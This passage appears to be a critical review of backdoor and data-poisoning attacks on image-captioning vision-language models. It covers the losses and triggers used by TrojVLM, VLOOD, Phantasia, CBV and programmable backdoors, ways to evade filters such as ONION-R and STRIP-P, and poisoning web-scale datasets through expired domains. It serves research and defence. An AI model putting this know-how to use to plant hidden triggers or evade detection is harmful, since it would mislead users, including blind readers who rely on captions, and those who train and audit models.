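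The other scores suggest that the inserted sentence displaced some of the description. On Flickr8k, triggered images scored higher than ordinary ones on BLEU-4 (38.8 against 36.3) but lower on METEOR (30.5 against 31.4). The other two datasets showed the same pattern. Shorter captions could explain it, because METEOR gives more weight than BLEU-4 does to how much of the human caption the machine's caption covers. With "banana" as the target, neither score changed by more than half a point on any dataset.

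When Li and colleagues adapted BLIP-2 to captioning, they trained the image encoder as well as the adaptor, and reached CIDEr scores of 144.5 to 145.8 on COCO. Lyu and colleagues trained only the adaptor, although they say that they followed BLIP-2's own set-up, and reached 134.7. A victim who also trained the image encoder of a backdoored model would change the part that the backdoor relies on, and neither of Lyu's papers tests whether the backdoor would survive.

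### What the second loss adds

To measure the effect of the semantic-preservation loss, Lyu and colleagues repeated the Flickr8k attacks without it.

| Target text | Success: first loss only → both | CIDEr on triggered images: first loss only → both |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 96.1% → 97.6% | 112.9 → 116.5 |
| Sentence | 97.9% → 97.9% | 108.4 → 114.3 |
| Web address | 97.4% → 98.8% | 113.3 → 115.6 |

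The second loss raised CIDEr by 2% to 5% and success by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is 15 captions if the test set had the usual 1,000 images. Without it, captions for triggered images still scored close to the clean captioner's 113.5, so phrases like "eating a spoon" must have been uncommon. Lyu and colleagues report one result for each setting, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. The backdoor clearly comes from the poisoned pairs and the ordinary loss.

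### A few vectors out of 257

Lyu and colleagues also tested which part of the image the target text depends on. When they kept only the 1% of image vectors that contained the trigger and set the rest to zero, the success rate stayed high. In one example, the captioner wrote the target sentence followed by "a man wearing a white shirt and black pants". When they set every vector to zero, it wrote only the description of the man, which is evidently its default when it has no image.

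BLIP-2's encoder cuts the image into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and adds one vector for the whole image. One per cent of 257 vectors is about three, and a patch 20 pixels wide in the corner touches four squares. A few vectors are therefore enough to produce the target text. The experiment doesn't show that they are necessary, because the encoder exchanges information between squares, so other vectors may also carry signs of the trigger. Setting only the trigger's vectors to zero would test this and would be more useful for cleaning the image.

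The size of the squares may also explain why small triggers worked less well. A patch 5 pixels wide fills 13% of one square and succeeded 66.4% of the time. A 10-pixel patch fills about half a square and succeeded 83.1% of the time. A 30-pixel patch covers four whole squares and succeeded every time. The patch's position made little difference.

### VLOOD: attacking without the original data

TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has all of the victim captioner's training data. VLOOD drops this assumption. The attacker starts with a clean, trained captioner and 3,000 image-caption pairs from a different dataset. They make a poisoned copy of each pair, adding a noise patch to the image and "bad model with backdoor injection" to the caption. For example, Lyu and colleagues used pairs from COCO to attack a captioner trained on Flickr8k. One pass through the data took about eight minutes on a single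 graphics card, and the attack needed 3 to 18 passes.

The two datasets are fairly similar, since both consist of everyday photographs with short human captions. Using holiday photographs to attack a captioner of medical scans would be a much harder test.

With ordinary training on these 6,000 pairs, the target text appeared in 99.9% of captions for triggered images, but also in 62.7% of captions for clean ones. Users would soon abandon such a captioner. VLOOD adds three things to ordinary training to keep the target text out of captions for clean images.

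The first is a clean-knowledge loss, for which the attacker keeps an unchanged copy of the original captioner. On clean images, the attacked captioner $\tilde F$ has to give every possible next word about the same probability as the original $F$ does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}=\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\sum_{w}F(w)\,\log\frac{F(w)}{\tilde F(w)}\Big]$$

If the original captioner gives "dog" a probability of 60% and "puppy" 30%, the attacked captioner has to match both probabilities. Training on the human caption instead would reinforce only the word that caption contains, and would gradually shift the captioner towards the style of the new dataset.

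The second addition is a consistency loss for the poisoned pairs. It measures the distance between the predicted vectors $\hat e_i$ and the vectors $e_i$ of the words in the poisoned caption, and converts it to a number below 1:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat e_i-e_i\rVert_1,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{poisoned}}\Big[\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}\Big]$$

The third is a weight $\lambda$ that shifts during training:

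$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM, clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\big)+\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM, poisoned}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

After each pass, $\lambda$ rises if the captioner did better on the clean pairs and falls if it did better on the poisoned ones, so the next pass gives more weight to the group with the worse results.

Lyu and colleagues tested these additions on Flickr8k.

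| Training | False triggers | CIDEr, ordinary images | Success | CIDEr, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 111.9 | 99.9% | 111.4 |
| + clean-knowledge loss | 0% | 114.0 | 0% | 111.6 |
| + consistency loss | 85.2% | 107.6 | 99.9% | 109.5 |
| + shifting weight | 0% | 104.0 | 99.9% | 109.7 |
| + both added losses | 0% | 114.1 | 0% | 111.6 |
| All three (VLOOD) | 0% | 115.0 | 99.9% | 110.7 |

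With a fixed weight, the clean-knowledge loss removed the backdoor altogether, presumably because the model could match the original captioner most easily by changing little. The shifting weight alone stopped the false triggers, but captions for ordinary images got worse. With all three additions, the attack kept its success rate, and captions for ordinary images scored slightly above the clean captioner's 113.5.

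The consistency loss may contribute nothing to training. $S$ adds up the differences over every number in a word's vector, and a large language model's word vectors typically have thousands of numbers. If 2,000 numbers each differ by 0.01, $S$ is 20 and the loss is already within a few billionths of its maximum. Halving all the differences would lower the loss by less than 0.0001, which is too little to have much effect on training. The formula adds the differences, but if the code averages them, this objection doesn't apply.

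The results don't settle the question. Adding the consistency loss to the clean-knowledge loss changed almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues never tested the clean-knowledge loss and the shifting weight together without the consistency loss. In the closest experiment, they replaced the consistency loss with a second copy of the ordinary loss on poisoned pairs, and CIDEr on ordinary images fell to 103.7. But this doubled the weight of that loss, which could have caused the drop.

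VLOOD also succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on Flickr30k and COCO, with no false triggers. Once the target text was deleted, captions for triggered images scored 5% and 9% below the clean captioner's. The method preserved performance less well in question answering, where accuracy on ordinary images fell from 45.0 to 39.4 on one dataset and from 66.1 to 60.9 on another.

Other researchers have since tested both attacks on newer models, with mixed results. In the COCO experiments in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, TrojVLM succeeded 100% of the time on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, while VLOOD succeeded 81.6% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 99.8% on Qwen3-VL. But on Qwen3-VL, VLOOD reduced CIDEr on ordinary images to 25.0, while the other five attacks left it between 66.0 and 79.2. The researchers attribute the low score to VLOOD's added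 losses, which were meant to protect it. TrojVLM had the lowest CIDEr of the six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, at 107.7, but the highest on Qwen3-VL, at 79.2.

### Comparisons with other attacks

Both papers compare their method with six older attacks. Two of these share only a name and a few features with the originals.

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can add training data but cannot control training. The attacker takes photographs of one subject, such as Joe Biden, and alters them imperceptibly so that an image encoder produces features like those of Donald Trump. The captions correctly mention Biden, so the pairs look normal to a person. After training, the model calls Trump "Biden" in unaltered photographs. As few as 50 poisoned examples can be enough. The attack uses no trigger, so it is data poisoning without a backdoor.

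Lu, Pang and colleagues introduced AnyDoor in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). The attack changes neither the training data nor the model. The attacker calculates a pattern that works on many images, and could stick it on a camera lens. The model then answers normally unless a question contains a chosen word. Because the pattern is made for a normally trained model, it is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor.

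Lyu and colleagues turned Shadowcast and AnyDoor into ordinary backdoors by training the adaptor on poisoned pairs. Their "Shadowcast" has a trigger as large as the image, and their "AnyDoor" has a patch in each corner. The comparison is therefore some evidence about different triggers, but not about how the original attacks perform. In the VLOOD paper, "Shadowcast" and another attack with an image-sized trigger both got a CIDEr of 6.9 on triggered Flickr8k images, and all their other scores on those images were also identical. Both captioners probably gave every triggered image the same caption.

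The attacks with small patches are more informative. On triggered Flickr8k images, an attack using a plain, randomly placed patch and ordinary training reached a CIDEr of 111.6, slightly above VLOOD's 110.7. On COCO, VLOOD scored higher, with 122.1 against 115.0. VLOOD's advantage was larger on ordinary images, where the plain-patch attack reduced CIDEr to 46.7 on Flickr8k and VLOOD kept it at 115.0.

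### A tampered model, not just tampered data

In both papers the attacker runs the training, and the benchmark *BackdoorVLM* classifies such attacks separately from data poisoning. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, says both attacks work without direct access to the original training data, but only VLOOD does.

Part of TrojVLM would probably still work with tampered data alone, since the ordinary loss produced nearly the same success rate as the full method. However, the backdoor might be weaker, because the poisoned pairs would lose the equal weight that TrojVLM's formula gives them.

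### Captions scored without the target text

Lyu and colleagues delete the target text from a triggered image's caption before scoring it. For example, if the human caption is "a brown dog runs across the wet grass" and the captioner writes the same words with "i have successfully attacked this model, lol" after "dog", BLEU-4 is 1 with the insertion deleted and about 0.33 with it left in. Deleting the text is a reasonable way to test whether the captioner still describes the picture. But the papers' claim that an attack preserves meaning applies only to the remaining words, so a caption containing an announcement of the attack can still get a perfect score.

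The VLOOD paper says that Lyu and colleagues scored captions for ordinary images without deleting the target text, but one result contradicts this. With ordinary training, 62.7% of these captions contained the target text, yet BLEU-4 was 36.4, against 36.9 for the clean captioner. If those captions had about ten words, a five-word phrase in 62.7% of them should lower BLEU-4 by more than a quarter. Either Lyu and colleagues deleted the text here too, or one of the numbers is wrong.

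The reverse problem may affect the plain patch in a random place. Its BLEU-4 on ordinary Flickr8k images was 22.0, about the score expected if almost every caption still contained the target text, yet its reported false trigger rate is zero. Nothing in the paper confirms that Lyu and colleagues deleted the text in some tests and not in others, but if they did, VLOOD's large advantage on ordinary images could partly come from the scoring.

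Lyu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether captions from the attacked and clean captioners had similar meanings. For triggered images, it accepted 92% of VLOOD's captions and 90% of those from an attack that used a simple white square and ordinary training. The instructions were lenient. GPT-4 was to answer yes if one text contained even part of the other's meaning, so a correct description with "bad model with backdoor injection" in the middle would pass.

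Neither paper reports showing the captions to people. Most readers would notice either of the two sentences immediately. They might take a stray "banana" for an ordinary mistake. A web address could do harm even if it looked out of place, because some readers might visit it.

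## False captions that still fit the picture, 2025–2026

A patch in the photograph and "bad model with backdoor injection" in the caption are both easy to notice, and the poisoned training captions repeat the same words many times. Four papers published between December 2025 and August 2026 describe attacks that each remove some of these signs but leave others.

### A dog as the trigger

Shen and colleagues, again including Weimin Lyu, use as their trigger something already in the photograph, such as a dog, so they don't need to add a patch. They assume the attacker controls both the training data and the training process.

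The attacker first trains a small classifier on the output of the captioner's image encoder. It gives each training photograph $I$ a score $g(I)$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the photograph shows a dog. The attacker inserts the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" into the captions of photographs that score above a threshold and leaves all other captions alone. In the main experiments, 1% of the photographs were above the threshold. Because the poisoned pairs are so few, the training loss multiplies their part by a factor $\gamma$:

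$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

The table gives the results for BLIP-2, with CIDEr measured on photographs below the threshold.

| Dataset | CIDEr, clean captioner | CIDEr, attacked captioner | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 119.7 | 116.7 | 83.0% |
| Flickr30k | 96.6 | 92.3 | 100.0% |
| COCO | 144.5 | 139.9 | 96.2% |

The success rates for the two smaller datasets come from very few photographs. Each dataset has 1,000 test images, so a threshold that selects 1% of them leaves about ten. Shen and colleagues report rates of 50.0%, 66.7% and 83.0% for dogs in Flickr8k, one for each inserted text they tried. These are about what 6, 8 and 10 successes out of 12 would give. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 12 runs from roughly 55% to 95%. The COCO test set is five times larger, so its 96.2% is the most reliable rate among the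 three datasets.

The trigger is also narrower than the presence of a dog. Dogs are among the most common subjects in Flickr8k, so most photographs of dogs fall below the threshold and keep their true captions. The captioner has to learn to distinguish exceptionally clear examples of dogs from other dogs. Shen and colleagues do not report how often the phrase appears for dogs just below the threshold. They list better agreement between the captioner and the classifier as a possible improvement.

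When the trigger is an ordinary object, the attacker also no longer controls when the backdoor activates. Any user with a suitable photograph of a dog can activate it by accident, and the caption will then contain the same conspicuous phrase as VLOOD's captions.

Shen and colleagues tested one defence, an autoencoder that rebuilds each image before the captioner receives it. It mostly stopped attacks that add patterns to images, but their own attack remained effective because a rebuilt photograph of a dog still shows a dog. They did not test a defence that examines the caption.

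The attack depends heavily on control of the training. On LLaVA, it never succeeded when $\gamma$ was 1, and it reached 100% only when $\gamma$ was 1,000. An attacker who could only supply the same poisoned pairs might therefore have achieved nothing. (If the two losses are separate averages, as the formula in the paper has them, $\gamma=1$ already gives the poisoned pairs as much weight as all the clean ones. A factor of 1,000 should then have ruined the ordinary captions, but CIDEr hardly changed, so the code may calculate the loss differently.)

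### Making a captioner overlook cats

The second attack in the same paper changes the caption less conspicuously, by making the captioner stop mentioning cats. It uses a concept bottleneck, an extra layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. The attacker attaches this layer to the captioner, trains it, and uses its weights to find the concepts that contribute most to the word "cat". A further round of training then pushes those concepts towards zero. If $A$ is the layer's output and $\hat A$ is the same output with the chosen concepts set to zero, the loss is

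$$\mathcal{L}=\text{MSE}(A,\hat A)+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$$

The first term is the average squared difference between the two outputs. The second makes the captioner's normal output agree with the extra layer's output, so the damage carries over to the captioner itself. The third keeps the captions sensible, and without it the captioner wrote nonsense. Finally, the attacker removes the extra layer and releases the captioner with its original structure.

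Shen and colleagues took images that a clean captioner had described using the word "cat" and counted a success whenever the attacked captioner left out the word. On LLaVA, the success rate was 34.1% after training on Flickr8k, 70.5% on Flickr30k and 98.9% on COCO. Captions such as "a kitten eating a banana" or "an animal eating a banana" would also count as successes, but a separate analysis found that most of the errors were real substitutions, such as a dog for a cat.

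They describe the attack as working on a label absent from the training data, because they removed every caption containing the word "cat" before the last round of training. However, they kept these captions when they trained the concept layer, so the label was absent from only part of the training.

On COCO, the attack lowered CIDEr from 137.9 to 118.5, a fall of 14%. The success rates are consistent with a total of 176 cat photographs, or 3.5% of the test set. Wrong captions for so few images cannot explain that fall, so other captions must have become worse too. Because the backdoor affects cats in general, a buyer who tried the captioner on a few cat photographs would probably discover it.

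### How a fixed phrase gives itself away

In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) showed that two adapted defences could easily catch earlier attacks, before presenting their own attack. ONION-R modifies ONION, a filter that deletes improbable words, and STRIP-P modifies STRIP, which blends an incoming image with others.

ONION's test of one word at a time works poorly on a phrase of several words, because deleting "backdoor" from "bad model with backdoor injection" leaves a phrase that is still strange. ONION-R therefore works in rounds:

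1. A language model calculates the caption's perplexity, which is high for improbable text. If it is below a fixed limit, the caption passes.
2. Otherwise, the filter calculates the change in perplexity from deleting each word, and deletes the word whose removal helps most.
3. It repeats this until the caption passes or until the remaining words all change the perplexity in the same direction, which Tran and Nguyen regard as typical of normal sentences.
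4. It then deletes everything between the first and last words it has removed, to catch any leftovers of the phrase.

ONION-R cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%. If success requires the complete target text, deleting a single word of it would lower these rates, so they don't show how clean the repaired captions were. Tran and Nguyen also don't report caption scores for ordinary images after filtering, so it is unclear how much the defence damages correct captions. The damage could be considerable for captions that are unusual but true.

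STRIP-P is designed to detect attacks that replace the whole caption. It blends the incoming image with five others, has the model caption each blend, and calculates the perplexity of each caption. Blends of a clean image get different captions, so the perplexities vary, but if a trigger forces a fixed caption, every blend gets that caption and the perplexity barely changes. In Tran and Nguyen's tests on two attacks of this kind, STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones.

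Their descriptions of the method conflict, however. In the main text, the method measures how much the perplexity varies, but the algorithm in the supplement returns its average. Variation is the better sign of a fixed sentence, because an average would reveal the sentence only if it were unusually probable or improbable compared with ordinary captions.

### Answering a different question

Both defences look for text that stays the same or reads unnaturally. Tran and Nguyen's own attack, also called Phantasia, avoids both by making the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. If $q$ is the user's question, $q_t$ the attacker's, and $G(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger, the aim is

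$$f_\theta(G(x),q)=f_\theta(x,q_t)$$

In one hypothetical example, a car queries its model for the closest object and the model returns the second-closest. The answer names an object that is in the picture, so it would look reasonable in a log. The harm comes from the car treating that object as the closest.

The attacker is a model provider who fully controls the training but doesn't have the user's own data. The trigger is faint random noise over the image. The attacker first trains a copy of the model, the teacher, to answer the question $q_t$ about a triggered image. The attacker then trains the model for release, the student, to give the same answer about a triggered image when the user asks something else. Besides the usual loss on the words, two terms train the student to match the teacher's word probabilities and the teacher's attention to different parts of the image.

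For captioning, the attacker's "question" was an instruction to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. One triggered image produced "look through the glass and see the world in a new light". The slogans depend on the image, so they change as ordinary captions would when STRIP-P blends the photograph with others. They also read naturally, and ONION-R removed no words from them.

The attack's success is harder to measure. Tran and Nguyen used a large language model to judge whether each output met the attacker's aim. All of the outputs for triggered images passed, and none of those for clean images did. They also report an "attack success rate" based on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. For BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2, this rate was 20.42% on Flickr8k and 12.95% on Flickr30k. An output can meet the attacker's aim and still score low, because it is compared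 with one reference answer, and two good slogans for the same photograph may have little in common.

The training method matters less than the choice of target. Tran and Nguyen trained four other attacks to produce the same slogans, including one that only fine-tuned the model on clean and poisoned examples. The language model also accepted 100% of these attacks' outputs, and the fine-tuning attack scored 14.89% on Flickr8k by the BERTScore measure. Those slogans would presumably also pass STRIP-P and ONION-R, but Tran and Nguyen didn't report testing this. If they do pass, an attacker who only supplies data might evade both filters. However, half of the examples in this experiment were poisoned, and such an attacker would normally poison a much smaller share.

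STRIP-P detected Phantasia when the attacker's question called for the wrong kind of answer. When the target question for captioning was "What is the largest object in this image?", the model gave answers like "A house", which made the triggered images stand out. Counting words would also have exposed them. A person who had asked for a description would notice a slogan almost as quickly, and a classifier trained to tell descriptions from other texts might too. The attack is therefore stealthy against the two filters, but its main captioning experiment did not produce believable captions.

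### True captions on altered photographs

In the attacks by Shen and colleagues and by Tran and Nguyen, the victim receives a finished model that already contains the backdoor. CBV, which Guo and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, is designed for an attacker who publishes a dataset but cannot influence the training and knows nothing about the victim's model. It is a clean-label attack, meaning the attacker changes only the training images, not their labels.

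When the label is a class such as "dog", the altered image only has to remain recognisable as a dog. A caption can be more detailed, and if it mentions a brown dog with a red collar on wet grass, all of that should still be true of the altered image. Guo and colleagues also require the attacker to keep the original caption word for word. Shadowcast, the attack that made models call Trump "Biden", is not a clean-label attack by this standard, even though its training captions are true, because the attacker chooses both the images and the captions. CBV can start from any existing dataset.

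To make the captioner call a person with the trigger a dog, the attacker can take a photograph of a dog, keep its true caption, and alter the image so that an image encoder produces features partly like those of a person with the trigger. Training then connects those features with the word "dog". Later, a photograph of a person with the trigger produces similar features, and the captioner writes "dog".

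Guo and colleagues make the alterations with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. Its score $s_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the image at each step to make it more natural. The attack adds two more directions:

$$s'_\theta=s_\theta+\lambda_I\nabla S_I+\lambda_T\nabla S_T$$

$S_I$ measures the image's similarity to the triggered photograph, and $S_T$ measures its similarity to that photograph's text description. CLIP, a public model that matches images with texts, computes both. Without the text, the attack's success rate on LLaVA fell from 85.77% to 74.47%. The diffusion model changes only the part of the photograph that matters most to an image classifier, usually the main object, so no suspicious specks appear in the background.

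The table shows the results on COCO, with 5% of the data poisoned and "dog" as the replacement for people.

| Captioner | Success | CIDEr, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.77% | 131.20 → 121.08 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83% | 119.61 → 112.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 84.12% | 140.33 → 136.67 |
| InstructBLIP | 87.71% | 132.43 → 131.31 |

Five older clean-label attacks, all designed for image or video classifiers, succeeded in 7% to 15% of tests on the same captioners. Most of the attacks that also changed the captions succeeded in 88% to 95%. CBV therefore loses little effectiveness by leaving the captions unchanged. It lowers caption quality, measured by CIDEr, by between 1% (on InstructBLIP) and 8% (on LLaVA).

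The false captions sometimes adapt to the new noun. A photograph of a boy standing at the water's edge was captioned "A little dog is standing on the beach, gazing at the sea". Someone who couldn't see the photograph would have no reason to doubt the caption. Another caption, less convincing, described three dogs sitting around a dining table. The attack worked equally well for stranger replacements, including replacing cars with jellyfish (84.31%) and pianos with cacti (86.25%).

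It is less certain that the training captions remain true. On a common scale of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the altered photographs scored 0.71 against the originals. Guo and colleagues aim to make the pictures look natural rather than keep them close to the originals, and they report no test in which people compared the altered photographs with their captions. For example, a redrawn dog may have lost a collar that its caption mentions. If the attacker started from a public collection such as COCO, a victim could find the altered files by comparing them with the official ones.

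Guo and colleagues tested four defences:

- Fine-pruning, which removes neurons from the model, did not weaken the attack even when it removed 10% of them, by which point ordinary captions had begun to get worse.
- TIJO, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by optimisation, detected about 30% of the backdoors.
- STRIP found similar entropies for clean and triggered images, as it had with the object-name attack.
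- Neural Cleanse, a defence for classifiers, did not flag the attack either.

The failure of Neural Cleanse is hard to interpret. For each label, the method searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to that label, then looks for a label whose pattern is unusually small. Guo and colleagues don't explain what they used as labels for a captioner. They also report the anomaly index for clean and poisoned samples, although the method normally calculates it for each label.

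### Choosing the caption after training

An attacker using CBV must choose the false word before poisoning the data. Lin, Jin and colleagues removed this restriction in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (August 2026). Their attacker contributes some image-caption pairs to the victim's training data but has no control over the training.

In each poisoned pair, a small picture covers the top left corner of a photograph, and the caption describes the small picture instead of the photograph. For example, a photograph of a climber on a cliff might have a camel in the corner and a caption about a camel. Every pair has a different small picture, so the model can't memorise one target and instead learns to describe whatever picture is in the corner.

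After training, the attacker can obtain a caption about almost anything by pasting in a suitable picture. That would be obvious to a person, so Lin and colleagues also calculate a less recognisable trigger for each caption. Let $t$ be the small picture, $\Phi$ a public image encoder and $\delta$ a faint noise pattern in the corner. The attacker looks for the noise that has the same effect on the encoder as the picture, averaged over many photographs $x$:

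$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x\oplus t)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $x\oplus t$ is the photograph with the picture pasted in. The other version of the trigger is a visible patch with no recognisable content.

Lin and colleagues trained the models on 3,500 image-caption pairs, some of which they poisoned, and tested them on Flickr8k photographs with small pictures that were not in the training data. The last column shows how often a clean model's caption counted as a success.

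| What the model received | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with pasted picture | 92.0% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 43.3% |
| Photograph with noise of up to 8 levels | 69.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Photograph with noise of up to 16 levels | 86.0% | 77.7% | 82.3% | 1.7% |
| Photograph with meaningless patch | 87.7% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 2.0% |
| Small picture alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 88.3% | – |

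The last column reports the test missing from the object-name attack. A clean model often mentions the pasted picture, as it should, but almost never responds to the noise or the patch, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the false captions in the noise and patch rows. The bottom row shows roughly the highest rate to expect, because the model's caption did not always count as a match even when the model received only the small picture.

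Lin and colleagues extended TrojVLM, a fixed attack, to several triggers and targets. It succeeded 97.57% of the time on pairs from the training data but never on a new pair. They also tested 200 captions for which they had no picture, generating the pictures with a text-to-image model. The stronger noise succeeded in 83.68% of these tests and the patch in 89.15%.

"Arbitrarily controlled" is too strong. A caption counts as a success if its similarity to the target is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, and captions can reach this with many details wrong. One target described a golden retriever with a red collar in front of a house with a white picket fence. With the fainter noise, the caption described a light-coloured dog in the snow near a building, omitted the collar and the fence, and scored 0.80. Another target described hot air balloons at night, and a caption that placed them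 in a clear, sunny sky scored 0.85. The attacker controls the subject of the caption, but these examples give little reason to think that the method could plant a particular number or name.

Several defences had little effect on the newer attacks. Flipping the image, or shrinking it and adding a border, reduced the success rate of BadNets, the older attack with a fixed patch, from 99.83% to zero, but reduced that of the stronger noise only from 93.5% to about 86%. Lin and colleagues had made this noise more robust after finding it sensitive to such changes. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains part of the model to remove a backdoor, lowered the success rate of the pasted picture from 92.00% to 89.33% and made the model worse at answering ordinary questions. A detector trained on the internal activity of models with BadNets backdoors caught at most 7.5% of the triggered samples.

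Lin and colleagues argue that poisoned pairs with such varied captions would not form a group that Spectral Signatures, which searches the training data for outliers, could detect. They report no detection rate. Even if they are right, a person or a simple program could look for the second picture that covers about 8% of each poisoned photograph. Lin and colleagues leave hiding this picture to future work, and they don't state how many of the 3,500 pairs they poisoned.

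### What a reviewer could notice

None of the four papers tested whether people would notice the attack, so the table compares what each design leaves visible. The first row covers the object-name attack of Fan and colleagues.

| Attack | In the triggered image | In the caption | In the training data | Attacker controls training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object name | Faint mark on one object | One wrong noun | Near-identical photographs whose captions differ in one noun | No |
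| Concept as trigger | Nothing added | Fixed, conspicuous phrase | The same phrase in many captions | Yes |
| Suppressed concept | Nothing added | Object misnamed or missing | No false captions | Yes |
| Phantasia | Faint noise | Natural text of the wrong kind | Slogans in place of descriptions | Yes |
| CBV | Faint pattern | Wrong noun, sometimes with matching details | True captions, partly redrawn objects | No |
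| Programmable backdoor | Faint noise or a visible patch in the corner | Description of a different scene | Pasted pictures and captions that ignore the rest of the photograph | No |

In three of the attacks, the attacker supplies a finished model, so it matters less whether the training data looks suspicious. The repeated phrase in the attack by Shen and colleagues would be easy to find in a dataset, but the attacker never has to publish one. CBV and the programmable backdoor have to survive any inspection of the data, and only CBV's poisoned pairs look normal when viewed one at a time. Guo and colleagues list TrojVLM in their comparison among the attacks that don't manipulate training, but its extra loss term requires the attacker to control the training.

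The evidence for attacks that use only poisoned data therefore comes from three attacks. The object-name attack and CBV succeeded more than 80% of the time in their main tests, and the programmable backdoor succeeded 60.7% to 92.0% of the time on Flickr8k, depending on the model and the trigger. CBV, however, assumes that the attacker publishes the whole dataset, which is a stronger position than adding a few image-caption pairs to someone else's.

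A sighted person would immediately reject a caption describing a camel beside a picture of a climber, but a blind person who relied on the caption would have no reason to doubt it, because it is fluent and consistent. The blind reader would be more likely to question Phantasia's slogan, although it is the only one of these outputs that the attacker designed to suit the scene.

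## How much poison is needed and how it could reach a training set

In most of the captioning experiments, researchers poisoned between 1% and 30% of the training data. In a small dataset such as Flickr8k, 5% of the 6,000 training images is 300 images, which one person could alter by hand. Developers train large image-text models on much bigger collections, such as LAION-400M, which lists 408 million captioned images from the web, and 5% of that is more than 20 million images. How realistic the published attacks are therefore depends on which dataset the attacker can reach and whether the attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples.

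### Three hundred images in three million

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) provided early evidence that poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough for an attack. Carlini and Terzis attacked models of the same design as CLIP, which has one network for images and one for texts, trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of phrases like "a photo of a basketball". It doesn't write captions, but the work is still relevant to captioning because many captioners take their image encoder from a model of this kind.

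Carlini and Terzis put a 16-by-16-pixel patch on different photographs and paired each one with a caption from the dataset that mentioned the target, such as basketball. The captions had to vary because training could have lowered the loss on a single repeated caption by changing only the vector for that text. When there are many captions, it is simpler for training to change how the image network responds to the patch.

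Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01%, and the backdoor then caused a wrong classification about 50% of the time. Fan and colleagues poisoned about the same number of images in Flickr8k, but that was 500 times the share. Carlini and Terzis's model also trained on each poisoned image 30 times, once in each pass through the data. They didn't connect the poisoned image network to a language model, so nobody knows how often a captioner built on it would have written the wrong word.

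Changing the label a model gives to one particular photograph took even less poison. Three poisoned image-caption pairs in 3 million were enough in 40% of the models trained.

### New pictures behind old captions

In 2021 it was still unclear how an attacker would get even 300 images into somebody else's dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described a way. Publishers of large image-text datasets usually distribute a list of captions and web addresses instead of the images, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains in those addresses expire, and anyone who buys one can put a different image at the old address. Later users will then download that image and pair it with the original caption.

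Carlini and colleagues calculated how much of each dataset was on expired domains and how much an attacker could control for $1,000. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Dataset | Images | 5% of the images | Share on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 3.3 million | 165,000 | 1.04% | at least 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 600,000 | 1.19% | at least 14,000 |
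| LAION-400M | 408 million | 20 million | 0.71% | at least 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 37 million | 1.51% | at least 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 116 million | 0.29% | at least 230,000 |

An attacker could not have poisoned 5% of any of these datasets by buying expired domains, because those domains hosted at most 1.51% of the images. But $1,000 would have bought control of thousands of images in the smallest dataset and hundreds of thousands in the largest ones. An attacker could therefore realistically poison as many images in a web-scale dataset as the captioning studies did, but not as large a share of the dataset.

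To test the effect without harming anyone, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-type model on it. They changed the label of a chosen image in 60% of attempts and got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as unsuitable in more than 90%. Both tests targeted single images, so they are evidence of targeted poisoning at this scale but not of a backdoor.

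The attacker in this scenario controls the pictures but not the captions, which rules out several of the attacks on captioners. The attacker could not plant "you are under attack", because no caption in the dataset contains it. To make a model call marked dogs cats, the attacker would have to find captions that already mention cats, and the rest of each caption would seldom fit the new picture. Adding an unmarked original for each poisoned image would be harder still, because it requires two captions that differ by a single noun. CBV, which alters images but keeps their true captions, suits this route best, but Guo and colleagues tested it with 5% of the data poisoned.

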